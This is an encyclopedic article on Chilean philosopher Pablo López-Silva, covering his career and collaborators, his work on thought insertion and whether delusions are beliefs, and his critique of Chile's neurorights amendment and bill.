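# Pablo López-Silva: Philosopher of Mind and Psychiatry at the Universidad de Valparaíso

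## Training, university posts and collaborators

Pablo López-Silva is a Chilean psychologist and philosopher, and a full professor at the School of Psychology of the Universidad de Valparaíso. He works in the philosophy of psychiatry, which examines what mental disorders are and whether psychiatrists' concepts of them are coherent. His main subject there is delusion in schizophrenia, especially the symptom of thought insertion. He also works on the ethics and law of neurotechnology, which he took up around 2019, as Chilean politicians began to plan legislation on it.

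Psychiatrists usually describe a delusion as a belief that a person holds firmly despite strong evidence against it. The glossary of DSM-IV, an earlier edition of the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, defined it as a false belief based on incorrect inference about external reality, and excluded beliefs that the person's culture ordinarily accepts, such as articles of religious faith. Philosophers disagree about whether delusions are beliefs at all, and López-Silva has written about this question for years.

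Thought insertion is a delusion in which a person reports that someone or something else has placed thoughts in their mind. The thoughts can be ordinary. In *Making sense of the doxastic approach to thought insertion*, López-Silva (2024) repeats a psychiatric case published in 1970, in which a patient claimed that a television presenter could flash thoughts such as "the grass looks cool" into his mind.

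Neurotechnology covers the devices and methods that record or change the activity of the nervous system, from cochlear implants for deafness to headsets that pick up brain signals with infrared light. Neural data are information obtained by recording the structure or activity of a brain. López Silva and Madrid (2022), in *Acerca de la protección constitucional de los neuroderechos*, define them more narrowly as information that directly represents how the brain works and relates to an identified or identifiable person. The second condition is familiar from data-protection law.

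Neurorights are proposed legal rights that would protect the mind and brain from misuse of this technology. There is no settled list, but López Silva and Madrid describe the two best-known proposals. In 2017, the ethicists Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno proposed four rights: cognitive liberty, mental privacy, mental integrity and psychological continuity. The NeuroRights Initiative at Columbia University, led by the neurobiologist Rafael Yuste, argues for five: personal identity, free will, mental privacy, equal access to mental enhancement, and protection from algorithmic bias. Only mental privacy appears on both lists under the same name.

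### Degrees and posts

López-Silva trained first as a psychologist. According to ANID's *Pablo Lopez-Silva*, a profile on the site of Chile's national research agency, he received his licentiate and professional title in psychology from the Pontificia Universidad Católica de Valparaíso in 2010. He had worked there as a teaching assistant since 2008 and stayed on as a junior lecturer until 2011. He holds a diploma from the same university in attachment and early care, a branch of developmental psychology.

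His philosophical interest grew out of his clinical training. In *Thought Insertion and the Adaptive Role of Delusions*, a blog post he wrote as a doctoral student, López-Silva (2013) recalls that while attending patients during his psychology degree, he came to think that delusions had "a strong adaptive function", meaning that they were useful to the people who had them. He granted at once that the idea needed more argument.

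He moved into philosophy at the University of Manchester, where he completed a research master's degree in 2012 and a doctorate in 2015. According to his own page on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, Joel Smith and Tim Bayne supervised his dissertation on the philosophical problems that thought insertion raises. Bayne had already defended the doxastic approach to delusions with the philosopher Elisabeth Pacherie in 2005. This is the view that delusions are beliefs, though abnormal ones, and López-Silva's later work stays close to it.

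*Self Awareness and the Self-Presenting Character of Abnormal Conscious Experience*, a chapter López-Silva wrote at Manchester, assesses the claim that every experience includes a minimal awareness of oneself. The main argument for the claim appeals to a felt quality of "mineness", by which each experience supposedly presents itself as one's own. Thought insertion is an obvious test, since the patient reports a thought but denies that it is their own.

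López-Silva published an article in the journal *Synthese* in 2024, nine years after completing his PhD, but he wrote its first drafts as a doctoral student. In the acknowledgements, he thanks Smith and Bayne for their support with those drafts, and Roberta Payne for commenting on the article from a first-person point of view of schizophrenia.

As a doctoral student, he tutored at Manchester from 2013 to 2015 and held an external research fellowship at the University of Heidelberg in 2014. He joined the Universidad de Valparaíso in 2016 as *profesor adjunto* and became *profesor titular*, or full professor, in 2022.

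Online profiles disagree about his rank, mostly because of translation and outdated entries. *The Subjective Structure of Thought Insertion* (López-Silva, 2018) lists him as "Reader in Philosophical Psychology" in the Faculty of Medicine. Reader is a British rank just below professor, and was probably his translation of *profesor adjunto*. His PhilPeople publication list still calls him "Reader", but his self-description there says "Full Professor". The profile *Pablo López-Silva*, on a site of the publisher Frontiers, gives "Adjunct Professor", which a North American reader could mistake for a part-time teaching contract. ANID lists both Valparaíso posts as full time, though its record contains errors, including placing the university in Afghanistan for 2016 to 2022. His current title is clearly full professor, since *Dr. Pablo López Silva*, a page from CIDCL, the university research centre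 where he works, also gives *profesor titular*. The School of Psychology is now part of the Faculty of Social Sciences.

ANID lists five visiting professorships since he took up the Valparaíso post: the Institut Jean Nicod in Paris in 2017, the University of Illinois at Chicago in 2019, Oxford in 2023, Granada in 2024 and the City University of New York in 2025. CIDCL adds Warwick and Rikkyo University in Tokyo, without dates.

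Besides holding the chair, he is a lead researcher at his university's Research Centre in Cognition and Language Development (CIDCL), a young researcher at the Millennium Institute for Research in Depression and Personality (MIDAP), and an associate researcher at the Institute of Complex Systems of Valparaíso. He is also an international partner of a centre for values-based practice at St Catherine's College, Oxford. Values-based practice is an approach to clinical decisions that weighs what patients and clinicians care about alongside the medical evidence.

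López-Silva's Oxford connection has led to a regional forum in Chile for researchers and clinicians, which he directs. Universidad de Valparaíso's *Latin American Network in Philosophy and Psychiatry* lists the Oxford centre and the International Network for Philosophy and Psychiatry as the forum's two backers. The forum has members in Chile, Argentina, Brazil, Colombia and Mexico, and has held two workshops in Spanish on the philosophy of psychiatry.

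### Collaborators

López-Silva, a psychologist with a doctorate in philosophy, writes much of his work with co-authors who supply expertise outside his own training. One is his colleague Álvaro Cavieres, a full professor of psychiatry at the Universidad de Valparaíso. In 2021 the two published a Spanish-language book on psychopathology, *La Realidad Transformada*, and a critical analysis of "jumping to conclusions", the tendency to make a judgement on very little evidence, which some psychologists connect with delusions. They later wrote about hallucinated voices with Clara Humpston, a psychosis researcher, and about the difficulty people with schizophrenia have in perceiving social situations.

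Cavieres also drew him into the study of depression. In their joint papers on it, they defend the biomedical model, in which depression is an illness, and distinguish that illness from low mood. In the list at CIDCL, Cavieres is usually named first on papers about depression and social perception, and López-Silva on those about delusions and hallucinations.

López-Silva has also worked on thought insertion with Cherise Rosen, a researcher on psychosis, and José Araya of the Universidad de Talca. A 2023 chapter by Rosen, López-Silva, Aaron Mishara and Andreas Heinz proposes a "multimodal" model, in which inserted thoughts can take on sensory and bodily qualities as well as seeming to come from someone else. In 2024 Rosen, López-Silva and Araya published an attempt to combine predictive processing, the theory that the brain works by predicting its input and correcting its errors, with phenomenological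 psychopathology, which starts from careful description of what an illness is like for the person who has it. The two traditions have developed largely separately.

Tom McClelland came from the philosophy of consciousness. *Consciousness and inner awareness* (Farrell and McClelland, 2017) is an editorial for the *Review of Philosophy and Psychology* on inner awareness, roughly a person's awareness of their own experiences. The topic is closely related to thought insertion, a symptom in which a person is aware of a thought in their own mind but denies that it is theirs. McClelland later edited a book on thought insertion with López-Silva.

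López-Silva's first legal collaborator was Raúl Madrid, a full professor of law at the Pontificia Universidad Católica de Chile in Santiago, where he directs a programme in law, science and technology. Madrid has a doctorate in law and a master's degree in philosophy, both from the Universidad de Navarra in Spain. He and López-Silva sat on a working group with Yuste during Yuste's visits to Chile in October 2019 and January 2020, and published two articles on neurorights and the Chilean constitution. *Sobre la conveniencia de incluir los neuroderechos en la Constitución* (López-Silva and Madrid, 2021) opens with the mind–body problem, the question of how mental and physical properties are related. It then turns to constitutional principles and to how the wording of a legal norm must differ from that of a scientific paper.

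López-Silva himself took up the subject around 3 October 2019, when he gave a talk on neuroethical concerns about neuroprotection and lawmaking at a conference in Santiago on whether the time had come for neurorights. Neuroprotection is the wider aim of protecting people from misuse of neurotechnology, with or without new rights. Three years later, he and Luca Valera, a philosopher who works in bioethics, co-edited a book on the subject.

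Abel Wajnerman Paz has become López-Silva's most frequent collaborator in neuroethics, the study of the moral questions that neuroscience and its applications raise. Wajnerman Paz is an Argentine philosopher with a doctorate from the University of Buenos Aires, and has been an assistant professor of neuroethics at the Pontificia Universidad Católica de Chile since 2023. He had already developed an interest in mental privacy, a person's control over access to their neural data and to what it reveals about their mind. His *Curriculum Vitae* (Wajnerman Paz, 2026) lists earlier articles on whether mental privacy is a component of personal identity and whether neural data are part of the mind. He had also commented on the neurorights bill before a Senate commission in November 2020 and on the constitutional reform before a commission of the Chamber of Deputies in June 2021.

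The two wrote a 2024 article on threats to mental privacy with the legal scholar Fruzsina Molnár-Gábor. They published two book chapters in 2025. One, with three other authors, is about how Chile should legislate on neurorights. The other, with Gabriela Arriagada-Bruneau, compares Chile's regulation of neurotechnology with its regulation of artificial intelligence.

A smaller group of papers fits neither field neatly. López-Silva has written with various co-authors on affordances, a term the psychologist J. J. Gibson coined for the opportunities for action that people perceive in their surroundings. He has also examined "4E" approaches to mental health with M. Núñez de Prado-Gordillo. Under these approaches, brain disorders do not fully explain psychiatric conditions, and the mind is embodied, embedded, enactive and extended, meaning that it depends on the body, action and the environment.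 Núñez de Prado-Gordillo also co-wrote López-Silva's review of what kind of mental state a delusion is.

### Edited books and funded projects

López-Silva has edited three books in English, two of them on neurotechnology:

| Year | Title | Editors | Publisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | *Protecting the Mind* | López-Silva and Luca Valera | Springer |
| 2023 | *Intruders in the Mind* | López-Silva and Tom McClelland | Oxford University Press |
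| 2025 | *Contextualizing Neuroprotection* | López-Silva | Springer |

*Intruders in the Mind* belongs to an Oxford series on philosophy and psychiatry. Clara Humpston and Matthew Broome wrote one of its opening chapters, *Delusional Beliefs and Thought Insertion* (2023). Humpston also co-wrote the paper on hallucinated voices, and Broome holds a grant that has supported López-Silva's research. In the more regional 2025 volume, contributors from philosophy, law and ethics report on their own experience of debates about neurotechnology in Latin American countries.

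ANID credits him with 49 articles, 20 book chapters and six books, but several articles appear more than once, often under both a Spanish and an English title. The Universidad de Valparaíso gave him an award for scientific productivity in 2025.

His main grants have come from FONDECYT, Chile's public fund for scientific and technological research. In 2018 he was leading a FONDECYT project, "The Agentive Architecture of Human Thought", on how people attribute thoughts to themselves or to others. A later FONDECYT project, "The Architecture of Delusions", helped fund his 2024 article on thought insertion. The Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, also funded the article through an award to Broome and the psychiatrist Giovanni Stanghellini for the renewal of phenomenological psychopathology.

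ANID lists five projects in all. The other three deal with the self in delusion, the syntax of natural language, and how people understand each other in dialogue. None of the five titles mentions neurotechnology. The 2022–2025 FONDECYT grant for work on the conceptual foundations of neurorights went to Wajnerman Paz.

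## Research on delusions and thought insertion

A patient of the neuropsychologist Chris Frith reported that thoughts such as "Kill God" came into their mind from a man called Chris. "It's just like my mind working, but it isn't," the patient said. López-Silva cites this report alongside one from Elyn Saks, who described her own psychosis in a 2007 memoir. Words came into Saks's head as ideas she was having, not as voices, yet she "instinctively knew they were not my ideas" and was sure the houses around her had put them there.

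Patients with thought insertion know a thought from the inside, as people ordinarily know their own thoughts, but deny that it is theirs. People don't normally have to work out whose thoughts they are having. Wilkinson and Alderson-Day (2016), in *Voices and Thoughts in Psychosis*, call this denial of a thought known from the inside the central paradox of thought insertion. López-Silva first used the paradox to test a theory of consciousness and later tried to explain how the symptom arises.

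### Mineness and self-awareness

The theory, which he had assessed in his Manchester chapter, is that every experience includes some awareness of oneself. One of its main defenders is the Danish philosopher Dan Zahavi. My pain is present to me in a way it cannot be to anyone else. Zahavi calls this "for-me-ness", or the minimal self. López-Silva takes Zahavi to mean that mineness is part of every experience, and that without it nobody could be aware of themselves as the subject of their experiences.

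In *Me and I Are Not Friends, Just Acquaintances* (2017), López-Silva argues that thought insertion undermines this claim. If mineness belongs to the structure of all experience, nobody can have a conscious thought without it, yet patients with thought insertion seem to have such thoughts. These patients still know that the thought is occurring in their own mind, so they have a minimal form of self-awareness. López-Silva concludes that mineness does little to explain it. He also reviews possible replies on Zahavi's behalf and finds most of them unsatisfactory, partly because they confuse different ways of being aware of one's own thoughts.

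The best reply came two years later in *Thought insertion and disturbed for-me-ness (minimal selfhood) in schizophrenia* (2019), where Henriksen, Parnas and Zahavi name López-Silva among their critics. They borrow a distinction from the philosopher Miri Albahari. Personal ownership means identifying oneself as the owner of a thought. Perspectival ownership means that the thought appears to its subject in a way it can appear to nobody else. Patients with thought insertion lose only personal ownership. They still find the alien thought in their own head, which is why it frightens them.

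This is a good defence of for-me-ness, but López-Silva had not denied it. Henriksen and colleagues themselves report his view that inserted thoughts lack mineness but keep for-me-ness. They also deny that experience contains any pervasive "I-qualia", so the two sides are closer than the exchange suggests. The two sides still disagree about whether perspectival ownership amounts to awareness of a self, or only to the fact that a thought occurs in one mind and no other.

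Henriksen and colleagues also argue that for-me-ness can be disturbed without disappearing. One patient described looking out from a point behind the eyes, with the skull visible at the edge of the visual field. In their account, thought insertion comes at the end of a long process. Patients first feel distant from their thoughts, then feel that they are not producing some of them, then become convinced that these thoughts are not their own, and finally attribute them to someone or something else. This objection is harder for López-Silva to answer, because his argument requires mineness to be plainly absent. But it also raises a problem for Zahavi's side. If for-me-ness just means that nobody else can have my experience in the way I do, it is hard to see how it could be disturbed, since even the most severely ill patient's thoughts stay private in that sense.

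Henriksen and colleagues also object to how philosophers use patients' reports. Much of the literature relies on two cases, Frith's and the one about the television presenter, and often takes the patients' words literally. One patient with schizophrenia denied that anyone was inserting thoughts into his head, and only further questioning revealed that he did have alien thoughts, which had not "entered" from anywhere. López-Silva had called for more cases in a 2018 review, but Henriksen and colleagues reply that more examples will not help unless clinicians explore what each patient means. His 2024 *Synthese* article partly addresses this objection, since it draws on his own interview with Roberta Payne about the months before her delusions.

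López-Silva has continued to examine theories that place a disturbed self at the centre of schizophrenia. In the forthcoming article *The Model of Schizophrenia as a Disorder of Ipseity*, he and Álvarez-Fernández ask how far a revised version of the best-known of these theories continues the original. "Ipseity" is another word for the minimal self.

### The missing sense of agency

The standard explanation of thought insertion is that patients still have the sense that a thought is occurring in them but have lost the sense of agency that usually accompanies it, the experience of producing the thought. The philosophers G. Lynn Stephens and George Graham proposed a version of this explanation in 1994. Shaun Gallagher revised it in 2004, arguing that the loss is part of the experience itself and that patients who deny producing a thought are reporting what they feel. The account makes sense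 of Frith's patient, whose mind seemed to be working but did not seem to be their own.

López-Silva argues that a missing sense of agency cannot be enough to explain thought insertion, because many ordinary thoughts arrive unbidden and people do not attribute them to someone else. He also doubts the account's comparison with bodily movement. A sense of agency may well distinguish a deliberate movement from a spasm, but people do not deliberately produce most of their thoughts. López-Silva (2020) had already defined an attribution of mental agency as assigning a thought to a *specific* agent, and the standard account does not explain why a patient who feels that they did not produce a thought concludes that Chris did.

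Its defenders can try to fill the gap. Matthis Synofzik and colleagues suggest that strange feelings, mostly at odds with how patients see themselves, accompany the thought, and that patients look for an outside source because they urgently need an explanation. This is plausible, but the feelings and the search for an explanation then account for much of what the loss of agency was supposed to explain.

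In *Thinking in schizophrenia and the social phenomenology of thought insertion* (2024), López-Silva describes what thought insertion is like for patients. They feel intruded upon and exposed, they lose the privacy of their own minds, and the boundary between themselves and others weakens. They may also experience thoughts as physical, which he thinks researchers often neglect. One patient in the literature felt alien thoughts enter his head and could point to the spot. Wouter Kusters, a philosopher who has written about madness, describes thoughts that have colour and weight and that race through the body. The standard account, which explains the symptom as a missing sense of agency, has trouble with its social side, because intrusion and exposure both involve another person.

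These features cannot define thought insertion, however, because some patients lack them. Henriksen and colleagues describe a woman who had thoughts about death that were not her own, but who could never work out whose they were. A theory of thought insertion has to explain both her case and that of the man who felt where the thoughts entered.

Ratcliffe and Wilkinson (2015), in *Thought Insertion Clarified*, question the standard account on different grounds. They point out that patients' reports are ambiguous. A patient who attributes thoughts to Chris might mean that Chris is thinking inside the patient's mind, or only that Chris places the results of his thinking there. They favour the second reading, in which the content of the thought feels alien but the act of thinking does not. If they are right, the problem does not lie in the patient's sense of agency over thinking.

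*Intruders in the Mind* (2023), which López-Silva edited with McClelland, takes up several of these disputes. López-Silva and Cavieres contribute a chapter on the error-prediction model, which traces the loss of agency to a fault in how the brain predicts the results of its own activity. They point out that losing the sense of agency does not by itself make a thought seem to come from outside. Humpston and Broome start from the Cartesian certainty that whoever thinks a thought must exist as its thinker, which most people never have reason to question. They ask whether thought insertion is better understood as a belief or as something closer to a sensory experience.

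### Whose thought is it?

Philosophers have also used thought insertion to argue against the principle of immunity to error through misidentification. In *Los límites del yo*, López-Silva and Méndez (2024) explain the principle with an everyday mistake. I glimpse the reflection of a passer-by in a shop window, take it for mine because our shirts are the same colour, and think "I am taller". I cannot make this kind of mistake when I say "I have toothache", because I do not first notice a toothache and then identify its owner. Sydney Shoemaker gave the classic statement of the principle in 1968, building on Wittgenstein.

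In 1999 John Campbell argued that thought insertion is a counterexample to the principle of immunity to error through misidentification, because the patient correctly identifies the thought but is wrong about whose it is. López-Silva and Méndez answer that Campbell changed the principle. Shoemaker's version concerns a speaker's use of "I" to report what they find by introspection, while Campbell's concerns the sense that a thought belongs to oneself. Thought insertion does challenge Campbell's broader version, but he never shows that it is the right one. In a second article from the same year, Campbell proposed a third version, in which an experience is mine if I am able to ascribe it to myself. Patients meet this condition because they report that the thought occurs in their own mind, even though they do not feel that they are its author. López-Silva and Méndez conclude that thought insertion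 does not refute the principle. Their case is strongest for Shoemaker's version, and they accept that someone could still defend the broader one.

They also disagree with Annalisa Coliva, who reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Coliva thinks that patients ascribe the thought to somebody else. López-Silva and Méndez think that patients ascribe it to themselves in an atypical way, as in "there are thoughts in my mind, but they are not mine". They emphasize that the patient says "my mind" and not "I", as if the mind were a container in which thoughts appear. Saks's report does not fit this pattern, since she wrote of "ideas I was having". That weakens their point about grammar but not their conclusion, because Saks was right that she was having the ideas and so made no mistake about "I".

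Part of the wider debate arises because philosophers use the same term differently. Gallagher says that patients keep their "sense of ownership", by which he means the sense that a thought is occurring in oneself. Coliva says that they lose it, but she means the feeling that the thought has arisen from the rest of one's mental life.

### Are delusions beliefs?

López-Silva uses the term "typology problem" for the question of what kind of mental state a delusion is. There are good reasons to doubt that delusions are beliefs. Some patients say only that it is "as if" someone could read their thoughts. Many show what psychiatrists call double bookkeeping, which means they live in the ordinary shared world and a delusional one at the same time, without revising either to fit the other. One alternative is that delusions are imaginings that patients mistake for beliefs.

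In *Creencias e imaginaciones* (2023), according to the abstract on PhilPeople, López-Silva compares this alternative with the doxastic approach and finds the latter better on conceptual, empirical and phenomenological grounds. In *Synthese* he defends the doxastic approach against phenomenologists such as Louis Sass, who argue that talk of belief misses how far the patient's whole relation to reality has changed. López-Silva sees no conflict, because a patient whose experience of the world has changed profoundly may also form beliefs that endorse or explain the change. He adds that the doxastic approach underlies most current neurocognitive models of delusion, which matter for treatment.

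This answers the phenomenologists' charge that the doxastic approach leaves no room for altered experience, but it does not show that delusions are beliefs. Double bookkeeping remains awkward for anyone who says they are. López-Silva replies that certainty comes in degrees and that a patient's conviction can vary over time. But patients who show double bookkeeping may be entirely convinced of something they keep apart from the rest of what they know, rather than simply less sure of it.

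### From strange experience to delusion

Most defenders of the doxastic approach think that an unusual experience causes the delusion, but they disagree about how much of the delusion's content is already in the experience. In the endorsement model, the patient experiences a thought as inserted by Chris and believes it, much as someone who sees rain believes that it is raining. In the explanationist model, the experience is vaguer, and the patient attributes the thought to Chris when trying to explain it. Someone can likewise conclude that it is raining from a tapping on the window and a change in the light.

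The endorsement model explains where the delusion gets its content, but it requires an experience as specific as "Chris inserted this thought", and many philosophers doubt that such an experience is possible. Explanationists need only a thought that does not feel like one's own, but they then have to explain why patients settle on such a poor explanation when relatives and doctors may be offering better ones.

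The philosopher Matthew Parrott raises a further difficulty for endorsement. If everything the patient reports is already in the experience, then the experience of Frith's patient must represent their mind as both working and not working. Michael Sollberger, who defends endorsement, points to the waterfall illusion, in which a stationary object appears both to move and not to move. López-Silva objects that people may see the two aspects in quick succession, and that what happens in vision may not happen in thought.

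His interview with Payne also counts against the endorsement account, which assumes that patients trust their experiences as other people do. Payne did not trust hers in the months before her delusions about aliens. The world looked like wallpaper to her, and she sometimes had to touch a coffee table to make sure it was real. Someone in that state might well accept a strange explanation. This is one person's recollection, though, and López-Silva accepts that other patients may be certain from the start.

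He suggests that both processes contribute to a single delusion. A person may see something behind a table and infer that it is a dog. Similarly, a patient who says that the radio inserted a thought may have had two experiences, one of an alien thought and one of a radio, and combined them in an explanation. When the supposed agent is absent, as Chris may have been, the patient picks someone at random from memory or the edge of attention.

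López-Silva offers this as a sketch, and admits that a full theory would have to specify which parts of a delusion come from endorsement and which from explanation. This is hard to do in the radio example, where he describes the patient as already experiencing the thought as inserted. That description brings back some of the difficulty that endorsement faced. It is also doubtful that patients choose the agent at random. In *Thought Insertion as a Persecutory Delusion*, a chapter of *Intruders in the Mind*, Langland-Hassan argues that thought insertion is a form of persecutory delusion, and that treatments for such delusions may therefore help. If thought insertion is persecutory, patients probably choose someone they already fear or suspect.

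### A 20-year study of symptoms

In *'Are these my thoughts?'* (2022), López-Silva, Harrow and colleagues followed 407 people for 20 years. They recruited the participants during a hospital stay and assessed them at six follow-ups. Some had schizophrenia, some had affective or other psychoses, and some had depression without psychosis. The researchers wanted to see which other symptoms go with thought insertion and with two related delusions: thought withdrawal, in which someone seems to remove a person's thoughts, and thought broadcasting, in which others seem to have access to them.

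The study found a different group of associated symptoms for each:

| Associated symptom | Insertion | Withdrawal | Broadcasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated voices | Yes | – | Yes |
| Bodily hallucinations | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Other hallucinations | Yes | Yes | – |
| Delusions of thought dissemination | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Delusions of control | Yes | Yes | – |
| Delusions of self-depreciation | Yes | – | Yes |
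| Sexual delusions | – | Yes | Yes |
| Fantastic delusions | – | – | Yes |
| Depersonalization (feeling detached from oneself) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anxiety | Yes | Yes | – |
| Depression | – | Yes | – |
| Negative symptoms, such as loss of motivation | – | Yes | – |

The participants probably came from Martin Harrow's Chicago Follow-up Study, which had the same design. In *Behind the opaque curtain*, Humpston, Harrow and Rosen report that the study recruited 555 people and saw them about 2, 4.5, 7.5, 10, 15 and 20 years later. About 63% attended at least four follow-ups. In *'An experience of meaning'*, Rosen and colleagues (2022) also used six follow-ups over 20 years. They found that delusions about thought were more common in schizophrenia than in affective psychosis at every follow-up except the last.

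Bodily hallucinations were associated with all three delusions, which fits López-Silva's view that researchers have neglected the physical side of thought insertion. This support is only indirect, since a person can have bodily hallucinations without experiencing thoughts as physical. A defender of the standard account would expect delusions of control, in which patients feel that an outside force directs what they do, to accompany a lost sense of agency over thoughts. Depersonalization fits theories of a disturbed self, but it was also associated with all three delusions, so it cannot explain why a patient has one and not another.

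The study cannot settle whether inserted thoughts lack mineness or whether delusions are beliefs, because both sides in those debates could accept every entry in the table. It also cannot show that strange experiences precede and cause delusions, because the uneasy period before a first episode lasts days to months, and the researchers recruited people already in hospital and then saw them years apart. López-Silva and colleagues hypothesize that patients build "pseudo-coherent realities" to give meaning to their experience of the world and themselves, drawing on both their existing beliefs and what they are going through.

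### The narrative self-model

Predictive processing offers a possible mechanism. How far the brain revises an expectation after a prediction error, the gap between expectation and signal, depends on precision, its estimate of how reliable each of the two is. In the simplest case:

new estimate = old estimate + *w* × prediction error

Here *w* is the precision of the signal divided by the combined precision of the signal and the expectation. If the signal is three times as precise as the expectation, *w* is 0.75, and the brain's estimate moves three quarters of the way from the expectation to the signal. If the brain set the precision of trivial signals too high, unimportant events would seem to need an explanation, and a passing thought could seem significant and strange.

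The equation describes how expectations change but not how the person experiences the change. In *The narrative self-model in schizophrenia* (2024), Araya, López-Silva and Rosen try to connect such errors of precision with the disturbances of the self that phenomenological psychiatrists regard as the core of schizophrenia. Philipp Sterzer, Mishara and colleagues attempted something similar for thought insertion in 2016.

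A narrative model might explain how patients make sense of alien thoughts without explaining why the thoughts feel alien. The narrative self is the account a person gives of who they are, but Henriksen and colleagues place the disturbance in the minimal self, before a person reflects on their experience at all. To test this, researchers would need to track both precision and experience in the same people before their first episode.

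## Chile's neurorights law and the concept of mind

Rafael Yuste has warned that anyone who can read and write neural activity will be able to read and write people's minds. In 2017 some members of the Chilean parliament invited him to speak about the risks at Congreso Futuro, a public science conference, and he began working with them on legislation. According to the Neurorights Foundation, which Yuste chairs, he met Senator Guido Girardi in January 2019 about a pilot constitutional amendment. On 2 October that year the online newspaper *El Mostrador* reported that the two men would propose an amendment. López-Silva gave his talk on neuroprotection and lawmaking the next day.

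López-Silva and Raúl Madrid joined the working group with Yuste, which met at the bioethics centre of the Universidad Católica's medical faculty. They submitted their first article on 29 January 2020, more than eight months before any senator filed a bill, which is probably why they present it as a reflection on the idea of legislating. When it came out in June 2021, there were two proposals to discuss. A footnote refers readers who want a critique of them to López-Silva's 8 June column in *El Mostrador* on the neurorights law, the concept of mind and neuroscience research.

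### The amendment and the bill

Girardi and four other senators from several parties filed the constitutional amendment, Bill 13.827-19, on 7 October 2020. The Senate received the neurorights bill, 13.828-19, the same day. The amendment's sponsors drew on a 2017 article in *Nature* by Yuste and the Morningside Group. The four concerns it raises about neurotechnology largely overlap with the five rights on the Columbia list.

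The senators first wanted the constitution to forbid any authority or individual from using technology to increase, diminish or disturb a person's integrity without consent. Congress settled on a more general text that names no neurorights. Law 21.383, enacted in October 2021, adds a paragraph to Article 19, number 1, which already guaranteed physical and psychic integrity. The new paragraph requires scientific and technological development to serve people and respect their life and integrity. Legislators must regulate how science and technology are used on people, and must "especially" safeguard brain activity and the information that comes from it.

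López Silva and Madrid describe how the law's wording changed. An earlier draft had "including" where the final text has "especially". The Chamber of Deputies objected that "including" made brain activity look like an addition to psychic integrity, and that courts might then exclude anything else the text did not list. Congress also removed the reference to consent. One deputy wanted to keep it, arguing that nobody knows where the technology will lead. Advisers to one of the sponsors replied that consent belongs in ordinary legislation, which can make exceptions for emergencies.

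According to Belisario, Villavicencio Miranda and Zúñiga Fajuri (2026), in *Neuroderechos en Chile*, the Senate approved the amendment's details by 39 votes to none, and the Chamber of Deputies approved the amendment in general by 143 to none, with one abstention. The Neurorights Foundation celebrates the unanimity as historic in *NeuroRights in Chile*. Belisario and colleagues find it worrying because it suggests to them that Congress barely debated the substance.

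The pending neurorights bill is stricter. In its original form, it would ban any intervention in a person's neural connections without free, express and informed consent, even in medical settings. It would also ban devices for accessing or manipulating neural activity if they could damage someone's psychological continuity or weaken their capacity to decide freely.

### The sponsors' case

The amendment's sponsors argued that the better scientists understand the brain, the more control other people can gain over it. They wanted the research to continue, which has already produced cochlear implants and spinal stimulators, so they looked to the law to prevent abuse. They pointed out that no human rights treaty specifically mentions psychic autonomy or identity. The Chilean constitution already protected personal data, but they thought information from the brain was too intimate to treat as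 just another kind. Girardi said that existing technologies could read what a person thinks and feels, and could implant feelings that are not the person's own.

López Silva and Madrid offer a better argument for the sponsors' side than Girardi does. Courts have developed the rights to privacy and freedom of thought mainly around outward things, such as what people say and do. Neither right clearly covers an unexpressed thought, so if a device could detect one, a judge would have few precedents to rely on.

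### A statute but no amendment

López-Silva and Madrid argued in 2021 that Chile did not need to amend its constitution. They say a constitutional guarantee is a principle and covers cases its drafters never listed. Article 19, number 4, guarantees respect for private life and, since a 2018 reform, the protection of personal data. A recording of an identifiable person's brain activity counts as personal data under Chilean law, whatever device holds it, so the constitution already protects it.

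This works well for recordings, but less well for Yuste's other worry, that someone might change what a person thinks or decides, because a manipulator doesn't need to hold any data. For that worry, López-Silva and Madrid fall back on the older guarantee of psychic integrity, which covers any attack on a person's integrity, at least in the abstract.

They admit that, by the same reasoning, a statute would also be unnecessary. They recommend one anyway because it would clarify for citizens and judges how a broad principle applies to an unfamiliar technology. They say the statute should protect neural data and stop anyone from using neurotechnology to alter a person's free decisions without consent. They imagine someone who experiences standing at the edge of a precipice without having left home. They also foresee that defendants in criminal trials might struggle to prove that someone else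 had controlled their actions.

López-Silva and Madrid insist that a court must be able to determine what the statute's terms mean. Many constitutional terms are vague, but judges can settle their meaning over time. The two argue that "mental integrity" and "psychological continuity" pose a greater problem because they depend on unanswered scientific and philosophical questions. If Congress put such terms into law, their meaning would depend on which judge or complainant was using them.

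This weakens their case for a statute. They want one for legal certainty, but by their account most of the vocabulary needed to write it does not exist yet. A statute could avoid this problem by regulating only what a court can readily identify, such as recording, storing or selling neural data. But their list of concepts that the law should already address includes the identity and integrity of the human subject "in the act of thought", which is no clearer than the terms they reject.

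They also oppose a legal guarantee of equal access to cognitive enhancement. Its advocates fear that only the rich will be able to afford better memory or concentration, and will use these to become richer still. López-Silva and Madrid reply that nobody knows in advance whether a given enhancement will do more good than harm. Borrowing a comparison from the bioethicist Leon Kass, they say it makes no sense to complain that the portions are too small if the food is contaminated. They add that equal access depends on public money, which makes it a decision for the government and not the legislature. They also argue that lawmakers would have to distinguish treatments that restore normal functioning from enhancements that go beyond it.

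The point about money is the weakest of these, since legislatures do promise access to schooling and health care. The uncertainty about benefits is more serious, and it also affects consent. Following the philosopher Nicholas Agar, López-Silva and Madrid doubt that anyone can give informed consent to a radical enhancement. A person can imagine running 20 kilometres an hour faster than normal, but not what it would be like to run at 500. López-Silva and Madrid would require providers to warn users that they cannot really know what they are accepting. But they suggest lightening the rules for clinical researchers by dropping the duty to continue a useful treatment free of charge after a trial and the duty to answer for any harm the research causes.

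### What the bill protects

In *Protegiendo la mente*, López-Silva and Madrid (2022) examine the wording of the neurorights bill. The bill's first article declares the aim of protecting physical and psychic integrity, but they point out that the text does not mention the psychic again. Instead, the drafters define "neural data" as information obtained from the activity of people's neurons. The drafters have either failed to protect what they set out to protect or assumed that the psychic and the neural are the same thing.

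López-Silva and Madrid distinguish three things that the drafters conflate. The neural is the activity of the brain. The mental includes anything that belongs to conscious experience, such as its unity. The psychological is the part of the mental that depends on a person's history. Someone's reaction to mistreatment at work, for example, draws on their values, expectations and self-image. López-Silva and Madrid concede that the line between the mental and the psychological is not sharp.

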